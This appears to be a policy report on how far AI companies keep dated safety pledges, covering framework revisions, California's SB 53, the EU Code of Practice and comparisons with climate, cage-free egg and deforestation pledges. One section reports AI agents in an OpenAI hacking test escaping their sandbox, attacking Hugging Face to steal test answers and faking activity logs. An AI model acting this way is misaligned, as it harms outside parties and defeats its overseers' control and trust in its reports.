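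All four pledges were due only once a particular event occurred. A company that drops such a pledge before the event occurs never misses it. A fulfilment rate that counts only pledges that fell due would leave it out, so the company's record would look no worse.

### Changes without a new version

Companies sometimes replace a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of which only corrected errors or updated links. Meta's replacement in March 2025 kept the version number 1.1 but made two material changes. The original text covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, the definition used in the Seoul commitments. Meta deleted "match or", so a model that only equalled the best was no longer covered. It also changed the wording of the trigger for withholding a model.

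The Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded the Seoul signatories, runs a website called Watchtower that logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Unlike Zhu's study, Watchtower doesn't measure what share of all changes companies fail to announce.

The Watchtower also records apparent violations, including some in which the company disputes what its framework requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Under its framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. According to Model Republic, two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz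 and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

If OpenAI's reading is right, the framework requires these safeguards only once a model has an ability that the company cannot reliably measure. If the critics are right, OpenAI narrowed the promise without changing its wording. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide which reading was right before the release.

### Revisions that correct a bad promise

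Companies can reasonably reply that a promise may turn out to be badly designed. The frameworks allow for updates, as METR notes, and so do the Seoul commitments. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits instead of treating every loosening as dishonourable. A rigid promise can direct staff towards work that does little for safety, and a company that expects to be attacked for correcting mistakes may be less willing to admit them.

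The circumstances behind a promise can also change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would help bring about a treaty or legislation, but that this had not happened (*The end of voluntary pauses*).

Some revisions make frameworks stronger. When Google DeepMind moved its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, it strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. A rule against any change would have prevented the improvements as well as the weakenings.

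This is a good argument for allowing revisions, but not for leaving them unexplained. xAI may have had a sound reason to drop its MASK limit, given AI Lab Watch's criticisms of the test. It may also have wanted to avoid being held to a limit that one of its models had already exceeded. xAI gave no explanation, so outsiders cannot tell why it made the change.

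## Deadlines set by law in California and the European Union

When xAI rewrote its framework in June 2026, it did not publish an explanation of what it had changed or why. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Legislatures set legal deadlines, so companies can't choose easy dates or postpone them by editing their own policies, and they can be fined for missing them. If deadlines make companies keep their commitments, legal deadlines should work at least as well as voluntary ones. There is still little evidence, because SB 53 took effect only on 1 January 2026 and the European Union's enforcement powers date from August 2026.

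### Time terms in SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Time term | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | From 1 January 2026 | Large developers |
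| Review the framework | At least once a year | Large developers |
| Publish a material change to it, with a justification | Within 30 days | Large developers |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | All; large developers must add risk results |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Large developers |
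| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days of discovering it | All |
| Tell an authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | All |
| Update an employee who has raised a concern anonymously | Monthly | Large developers |
| Share such concerns with officers and directors | At least quarterly | Large developers |
| Tell safety staff about their right to report dangers | A permanent workplace notice, or yearly in writing | All |
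| Keep the full text of anything redacted | Five years | All |

Only the first duty has a calendar date. The others recur or depend on an event, much like the companies' own promises, so companies still have some control over when they fall due. A developer can replace the three-month schedule with a different one by telling the state in writing. It also only has to summarise the assessments it has carried out. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a rule like this gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments unless the law sets a minimum standard. The 15 days for reporting an incident start when the company discovers it, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

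The statute settles much of the earlier argument over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others for use, and its report is due by then, so a report published 22 days later would be late. The statute exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might claim this exemption for an "experimental" version, but the claim would be hard to defend for a product offered to hundreds of millions of people.

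SB 53 also gives legal force to deadlines that companies set themselves, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to run a certain test by 30 June, it could be penalized for missing that date. But the statute requires no advance notice of changes to a framework, so the company could drop the promise the day before it fell due and explain the change a month later.

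The document that contains a promise may also matter. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it is unclear whether promises found only in the policy have the same legal force. Zhu found that the framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can see its list of changes but cannot check that list against the old texts.

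A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework, or if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. The maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the section on penalties doesn't mention them.

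New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a similar law, SB 315. All three states define a reportable incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena.

### The EU's voluntary code and the law behind it

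In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published a few weeks earlier, to show that they comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and demonstrate its compliance by other means.

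The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* is for providers of the most advanced models, whose risks could affect society as a whole. Its main time terms are:

- assess the safety framework at least every twelve months;
- send the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, each update to the framework within five business days, with a changelog giving how and why it changed;
- give the AI Office a report on a model before placing it on the market;
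- report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

The first two are from Zhu's account of the Code and the last two from a summary by the law firm BCLP. The incident deadlines follow the Act's timelines. The five-day deadline for framework updates is part of the Code, so a signatory that missed it would not automatically break the law, but would weaken its claim that following the Code proves its compliance.

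The European regulator receives framework updates much sooner than California's 30-day deadline requires, but California's rule is more useful to outsiders because the company must publish the new text and its reasons for the change.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can request information, demand access to a model, order a recall, or impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). As of December 2026, the Commission can therefore act only on newer models.

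Legal deadlines can also lead companies to relax voluntary ones. Microsoft cited regulatory obligations when it lengthened its review interval from six months to twelve, the maximum under both SB 53 and the EU Code. Both would have allowed it to keep the six-month interval.

### Who published on time

The deadline for publishing a framework was easy to meet, because the companies on METR's list, including all the best-known American developers, already had frameworks. The legislature knew this, since the statute's opening findings describe such frameworks as an established industry practice. Selection can therefore favor easy deadlines in law too, if lawmakers mostly require what companies already do.

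The approaching date prompted some companies to act. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, and xAI updated its own two days before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This resembles the rush before the Paris summit. The institute still found that some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

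SB 53 requires each framework to cover ten topics, from cybersecurity to the use of outside assessors. A company that had a framework online on 1 January could still have broken the law by leaving out one of these topics. California has not published a list of the companies whose frameworks comply, or even of those that count as large developers.

The 30-day rule is a better test because companies had not generally been justifying their changes. xAI may have failed to comply, since it did not explain its June 2026 revision and a justification would have been due by the end of July. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the statute doesn't define a "material modification", but it would be hard to call the removal of the MASK limit a minor edit. Revisions across the industry have not become clearer under the rule either. The strict silent revision rate was 60% before 2026 and has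 been 67% since, though Zhu had too few revisions to draw conclusions about cause.

### Two complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation of a breach in February 2026, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that the framework did not require the safeguards because substitute tests and its own experts had indicated that the model could not work independently for long periods.

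The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI published its safety report with the model, so this dispute is about the safeguards. In April 2025, before the law, it had released GPT-4.1 with no report at all. The legal deadline may explain the difference, but OpenAI had published reports at launch for other models when no law required it.

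A second complaint, in September 2026, is closer to a missed deadline. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on the danger of losing control of its models, and the Midas Project said it had not done so for its new Astra models. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation for Fortune in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, by the time it deploys a model, summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. If OpenAI had made these assessments but did not publish summaries of them by the release, it missed that deadline.

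### An incident that did not start the clock

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

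At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report within 15 days under the state's law on AI safety incidents, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

SB 53 sets a very high threshold for critical safety incidents. It recognises four kinds, and three require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When they wrote in July, it was unknown whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that a later outside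 investigation found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but it is still doubtful that the attack met the condition about catastrophic risk.

Even if the attack had counted, the parties would probably have disagreed about when the 15 days began. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state alleges that the company had missed or ignored warning signs for weeks. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

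On 16 November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents and had disclosed only 27 of them. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

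The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

### Too little evidence for a comparison

California does not appear to have imposed any penalty under SB 53, and no fine under the EU's rules for these models appears to be public. Companies may still have missed deadlines. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

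Nobody outside government can calculate how often companies fulfil most of these duties. On the default schedule, each large developer should have sent California at least three summaries of its internal risk assessments by December 2026, but the state's public records law exempts these summaries from disclosure. European companies send their framework updates and model reports to the AI Office, which does not have to disclose when it received them. It is therefore too early to tell whether companies keep legal deadlines more reliably than voluntary ones.

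SB 53 also sets dates for the state. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change which models and companies the law covers. From the same day, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed. Those reports will combine and anonymise the information, so the public may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies reported late.

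## What happened to dated corporate pledges in other industries

AI companies have set few safety deadlines, and most of those are recent. Companies in other industries have made thousands of dated pledges, for example to cut emissions or to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and many of those deadlines have passed.

Researchers have mostly either followed dated corporate pledges to see what happened or reviewed many kinds of agreements to find what the successful ones had in common. None of the studies below compares the fulfilment rates of dated and undated pledges, as Kirton and Rapson did for G20 governments, so they can't settle whether a date helps. They do show how often companies meet a date and what companies do when they expect to miss one.

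### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Many large companies report their climate targets and progress each year to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from businesses. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) used these reports to follow 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

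| Outcome | What the company did | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | Reported reaching the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | Reported a final result short of the target | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | Kept reporting to CDP, but stopped mentioning the target before giving a final result | 320 | 30.7% |

Companies were more than three times as likely to drop a target from their reports as to report missing it. For example, when 2020 arrived, the Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its target for that year in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

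Jiang and colleagues think that some companies removed targets they expected to miss, while others replaced them with more ambitious ones for later years. Because the companies kept reporting their emissions, the researchers could work out whether some of the missing targets would have been met. Among companies that had promised to cut their total emissions, rather than only emissions per unit of output, 63.2% would have missed. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% of these companies dropped their target in 2020.

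The fulfilment rate again depends on which companies are counted. Of the 721 companies that reported a final result, 88% met their target, but only 61% of all 1,041 companies reported meeting theirs. If the 63.2% held for every company that went silent, about 118 of them would have met their targets, and the true rate would be about 72%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that companies with other types of target did equally well.

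Even the 61% could be too high. It relies on self-reported data, and a company that met one 2020 target and stopped mentioning another still counts as having achieved its target. The sample also leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP. The companies that had set 2020 targets were already larger and had better environmental records than the others that reported to CDP.

The failures drew little attention. Journalists covered three of the 88, and Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the 320 disappearances. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that had failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. They detected no significant effect of failing on share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of news coverage or environmental ratings,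 although announcing a target had improved companies' ratings and press coverage.

The three companies whose failures did reach the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them in their own reports. After the articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2% worse, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two share prices are weak evidence, but the pattern worries Jiang and colleagues because it suggests that the public punishes companies that admit a failure and overlooks those that hide it.

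Scrutiny seems to go with better results. Companies that received more coverage of their emissions met their targets more often and dropped them less often. But in countries with carbon pricing or compulsory environmental disclosure, companies were less likely to achieve their targets, mainly because more of the targets disappeared. One possible reason is that a company under legal pressure loses less by dropping a target than by missing it. Another is that companies elsewhere exaggerate their achievements. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, and the countries also differ in many other ways.

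### Are the kept targets just the easy ones?

Jiang and colleagues found no link between a target's ambition and failure, although harder targets should fail more often if companies keep their dates mainly by choosing easy ones. *The effect of target difficulty on target completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016), an earlier study that also used CDP data, found that companies with more difficult targets completed a higher percentage of them. The relationship was stronger in high-pollution industries and for projects that required new knowledge, and weaker where companies offered financial incentives.

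However, the percentage completed differs from a fulfilment rate, which counts only targets met in full. Suppose one company aims to cut its emissions by 30% and cuts them by 27%, while another aims for 5% and manages 4%. Both have missed their targets, although the first has completed 90% of a hard one and the second 80% of an easy one.

These results count against the simplest version of the selection explanation, in which companies set dates only for work they have nearly finished. But they don't show that the targets or their dates caused the cuts, because companies also choose how difficult to make their targets. A company whose managers care about emissions, or already know how to reduce them, may set a harder target and get further towards it, and it might have made the same cuts without a target.

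### A time limit that someone else enforces

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a non-profit that checks companies' climate targets against what scientists say is needed. A company publicly commits to setting a target, then has 24 months to set it. Like the Seoul deadline, this time limit applies to producing a document, not to achieving the results promised in it.

SBTi used to remove companies that missed their deadlines from its public dashboard without comment. Since January 2023, it has marked them "Commitment Removed" instead, according to its *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023). Companies that had committed before the change got six more months. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net zero commitments due to scope 3 challenges* reports that 239 companies then had net-zero commitments removed, including Microsoft, Unilever and Procter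 & Gamble.

That number is a count, not a failure rate. It also overstates the retreat in one respect, because nearly 60% of these companies still had near-term targets. When SBTi surveyed companies about the obstacles, 54% of respondents cited emissions from their suppliers and customers, which they control only indirectly, and 53% cited uncertainty about future technology. Many had apparently promised to set a target before they knew how to reach one. Without the time limit, they could have kept describing themselves as committed to net zero.

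Pii-Tuulia Nikula of New Zealand's Eastern Institute of Technology told RNZ (2025) that several companies there had quietly left the scheme after publicising that they had joined. At least one was still promoting a commitment that had expired. A label from an outside body helps only if people check it, but the Seoul commitments have no such label to check.

### Cage-free egg pledges

Over the past decade, more than a thousand food companies, hotels and restaurant chains have pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, reports each year on how many have done it. Its 2024 report, as summarised by Agri Marketing, covered 2,599 pledges, of which 1,342 were due by the end of 2023. Companies had fulfilled 1,199 of these, or 89%. Another 2% had not finished but were publishing their progress, and 7% were not publishing anything.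 (Those shares add up to only 98%, so a few companies are unaccounted for.)

The alliance keeps companies that report nothing in the denominator and doesn't credit them with success. This makes its figure stricter than it might look beside the climate results:

| Denominator | Kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions targets: companies that reported a final result | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| Emissions targets: all companies, including those that went silent | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |
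| Egg pledges due by 2023: all companies, including those that report nothing | 1,199 of 1,342 | 89% |

The first and last rows look alike, but the last should be compared with the second. On that basis food companies did much better.

The rate later rose to 92% for pledges due by the end of 2024, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (2025), written for The Humane League, which founded the alliance. Both figures include companies that finished late. In an online discussion of the earlier report, *89% of cage-free egg commitments*, someone replying on the alliance's behalf said that the share for pledges due by 2023 had since grown from 89% to 93%. If the number of pledges stayed about the same, roughly 50 companies finished after the count. Some companies evidently kept working on their pledges after missing the deadline, probably because campaigners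 kept asking them to.

Foodservice Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge* gives a different figure, 82%. This is the share of companies with worldwide pledges that the alliance judged to be making good progress, so it includes companies that haven't yet fulfilled their pledges.

The 92% figure may overstate what the pledges achieved. A reader commenting on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* pointed out that the figure counts companies, not hens, so a small café chain counts as much as a supermarket. If the biggest egg buyers are the furthest behind, the figure exaggerates what has changed for the animals. Laws also account for some of the change. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones, and that ten American states have since restricted cages or the sale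 of eggs from caged hens. A company that sells only in those places may have kept its pledge by obeying the law.

The main limitation of the 92% figure is that it leaves out the largest group of pledges, the thousand or so (almost 40% of the total) that were due in 2025. Companies that chose an earlier date may have been those that found the switch easiest. No overall completion rate for the 2025 pledges appears to be public yet, but several large companies have missed theirs. One is the American supermarket chain Kroger, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* (2026). Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge* reports that Chick-fil-A, whose deadline is the end of 2026, has warned that it may miss it and blames bird flu.

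Some companies kept their cage-free egg pledge in one region but not in another. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, lists ten international companies that had promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and had not confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels met its pledge in 2025, but none in Greater China did. Unilever had reached 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but 7% in Asia and Oceania at the last count, for 2023.

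What these companies did about their deadlines looks familiar from the AI cases:

- Unilever said it would end its commitment to reach 100% worldwide.
- Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and elsewhere will "continue to monitor" whether they are available and affordable.
- Sodexo, a catering company, moved its deadline to as late as 2035 for countries where few suppliers are ready.
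- Radisson, a hotel group, said it would concentrate on doing the work and not set new public dates where it could not yet see a credible way to meet them.

Kraft Heinz replaced a dated pledge with an open-ended one for most of the world, so its monitoring there can never be overdue. Radisson's position is easier to defend, since a date that nobody believes in is of little use. It resembles Anthropic's decision not to set another date for its work on data retention. The Humane League's campaign page *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* adds that some companies have quietly removed deadlines from their websites and others have stopped publishing their progress. These are campaigners' examples of bad behaviour, so they show how deadlines can fail but not how often they do.

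### Deforestation and the trouble with distant dates

By 2017, at least 477 companies that trade in or buy products such as palm oil, soy, beef and timber had pledged to eliminate deforestation from their supply chains. Garrett, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Criteria for effective zero-deforestation commitments*, drew up eleven criteria for an effective pledge and applied them to 52 pledges by some of the most influential companies. They assessed the design of the pledges before many of the deadlines arrived, so their study doesn't show what share of the pledges due in 2020 was kept.

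Unlike the other studies, it argues that a distant deadline can make things worse. Suppose a company announces in 2016 that from 2020 it will not buy palm oil from newly cleared land. Its growers then have four years to clear as much forest as possible. The company could keep its pledge and still have caused some of the deforestation it wanted to prevent.

Companies can remedy this by setting a cut-off date as well as an implementation deadline. The deadline is when the company must start refusing such products, and the cut-off date determines which land counts as newly cleared. If a company says in 2016 that it will refuse palm oil from any land cleared after 2008, growers gain nothing by rushing to clear land before the deadline, provided the company can find out when the land was cleared. Traders of Brazilian soy adopted a 2008 cut-off in their Soy Moratorium, an agreement not to buy soy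 from recently cleared parts of the Amazon.

Around half of the pledges that covered all of a company's products took effect immediately, in 2016 or 2017. Companies allowed more time in pledges specific to palm oil. Of these six pledges, three were due in 2020 and one had no date.

Garrett and colleagues prefer immediate deadlines, but they note that a supplier that loses a buyer overnight may keep clearing forest and sell to a less strict buyer, when it might have stopped if given a little time. They suggest that companies begin at once but allow a short grace period for suppliers with a clear plan. That seems sensible, although it relies heavily on the company's judgement about which suppliers have one.

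The Soy Moratorium is the most encouraging example of a dated corporate pledge. Researchers have found that it contributed to lower deforestation in the Amazon, though some of the clearing may have moved to other regions. Nobody could separate the effect of its cut-off date from the effects of other measures. Traders refused to buy from offenders, whom they could identify using satellite monitoring and a public register of properties, and the Brazilian government was tightening its own enforcement at the same time.

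### Agreements between companies and governments

Under England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, launched in 2011, businesses and other organisations made voluntary pledges to the government about food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. To help plan an evaluation of the deal, *Voluntary agreements between government and business* (Bryden et al., 2013) reviewed 47 studies of 36 voluntary agreements in various countries. Half of the studies were about environmental agreements.

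The review is useful mainly for understanding what an evaluator can measure. Researchers found it extremely difficult to tell whether companies had met targets that had no numbers or no time frame. This doesn't show that companies try harder when they have a deadline. Bryden et al. also defined voluntary agreements partly by their "time schedules", so they probably missed many open-ended ones.

They concluded that agreements were likely to work best with real sanctions, or with credible monitoring that the public hears about. They called this tentative because the evidence was thin and they had not graded the quality of the studies. They also observed that some of the most effective agreements were hardly voluntary, since companies that stayed out faced a costly tax or another heavy penalty.

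Industries sometimes missed even clear targets. The British drinks industry agreed to put health information on 50% of alcohol labels but reached only 15%, mainly because some large producers never joined. Meeting a target did not always mean that the agreement had caused the improvement. In a British agreement on energy efficiency, chemical companies were already working towards the target under another programme. Bryden et al. also warn about baselines set before an agreement, since a company that agrees in 2010 to a 20% cut from its 2000 level may already have made most of that cut.

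In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) combined the evaluation's results and found little evidence that the deal had improved public health. By May 2017, 776 organisations had joined. Each had agreed to submit a plan and then a progress report every year, but the reporting was poor and inconsistent. Few pledges had measurable targets, and there was no penalty for doing nothing. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the deal, and the organisations that joined preferred pledges to inform customers over pledges that might reduce sales.

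The evaluators also asked whether the deal had led organisations to do anything new. For most of what the partners reported, the answer was no:

| Area | Share of actions that the deal probably prompted |
|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

One business participant guessed that 99% of the pledges "will be what people are doing, anyway".

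This complicates the selection explanation for AI, because organisations filled the Responsibility Deal with easy work even though it generally lacked measurable, time-bound targets. If AI companies do the same, their undated promises will also include many they were already keeping, and comparing them with dated promises will understate any effect of selection. The White House scores may partly reflect this, since a company could earn points for its existing practice.

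Knai and colleagues recommend that future agreements have measurable, time-bound targets, independent monitoring, and a check on whether companies are doing anything extra. The Responsibility Deal lacked nearly all of these features, so it couldn't test whether an agreement that had them would work. The evaluation also gives Bryden's review little independent support, because four people worked on both papers.

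### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The main limitation of the AI cases is that there are so few. Jiang and colleagues had 1,041 companies, so they could compare industries and countries. METR lists twelve AI developers with a safety framework, and one developer, such as Anthropic, can account for most of the dated promises in a given year. Researchers won't be able to make statistical comparisons like those in the climate research for some time, if ever.

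AI companies are easier to watch because there are few of them. Journalists covered only three of the 88 failed climate targets, while one magazine, Fortune, covered OpenAI's computing pledge, Google's missing safety report and xAI's launch of Grok 4 without one. If press attention helps make companies keep their promises, AI companies should have a better record than the climate results suggest. But the coverage is patchy, because a model released without a safety report is a more obvious story than a sentence dropped from the next version of a framework.

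The disappearing targets are therefore the climate finding most likely to apply to AI. Most of the 320 targets that disappeared did so before their final year, and several AI developers similarly weakened their promises to pause before those promises came due. Anyone tracking AI promises should therefore save the original wording, check it well before the deadline, and include dropped promises in the total when calculating the share kept.

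It will be harder to find out what happened to AI safety commitments. Jiang and colleagues could estimate how many of the abandoned targets companies would have missed, because the companies kept publishing their emissions in tonnes. Egg buyers can also state what share of their eggs is cage-free. AI safety has no such common unit. If Anthropic dropped its goal of completing a "strong majority" of its security improvements, outsiders would have no published series of figures to work out how close it had come. Promises to publish a document are the exception, and they are fairly comparable to SBTi's 24-month limit.

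Outside pressure on AI companies also differs from the pressure on egg buyers. The egg campaigners had one demand that any shopper could understand, and 84 organisations repeated it for years, backed by laws in many places. Groups such as the Midas Project have to follow dozens of technical promises, and the companies dispute what many of them mean. The Seoul deadline was the nearest AI equivalent to an egg pledge, with a single demand and a common date. Six of the 13 companies that still needed a framework met it, compared with 89% for the egg pledges. The two rates aren't really comparable, because some egg buyers had ten years while the AI companies had nine months, and the 89% includes pledges fulfilled late. A safer conclusion is that egg campaigners got some results after the deadline by continuing to count who had kept their pledges. There was little such counting after the Paris summit.

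Ten-year pledges are a poor template for AI because the technology changes so quickly, and the argument against distant deadlines is stronger here than it is for forests. A food company that promised in 2016 to go cage-free by 2025 knew what a cage-free barn looked like, and still faced bird flu and a shortage of suppliers. An AI company can't know what its models will be able to do in three years, let alone nine. The harm from delay is also less predictable. If a supermarket switches two years late, hens suffer for two more years, but an AI safeguard that is two years late may arrive several generations after the model that needed it. The equivalent of a cut-off date would be a rule that covers every model released since the promise, including those released before the protections were ready.

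The deforestation research also shows how competition can weaken a pledge. Suppliers who lose one buyer can sell to another, and clearing can move from the Amazon to places with fewer rules. Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The argument is reasonable for a pause, which is expensive and gives competitors an advantage. It is a poor excuse for missing a deadline to publish a report or a framework, because competitors gain little from that. Evidence from other industries suggests that the success of expensive pledges depends heavily on how much of the market signs up. AI has an advantage here because about a dozen companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Broad participation was much harder to achieve in soy, where companies with any deforestation policy handled only 11% of the world's crop.

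AI companies could face the same perverse incentive as FedEx and Kraft Heinz. Critics can easily count the moved deadlines and partly finished goals that Anthropic publishes, but not the promises that xAI dropped without comment. If criticism falls mainly on companies that disclose their failures, other companies will learn to disclose less. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce their climate results on set dates, as they do with their earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look. For AI safety, that would mean every developer reporting on the same day what happened to each promise, including those it no longer mentions.
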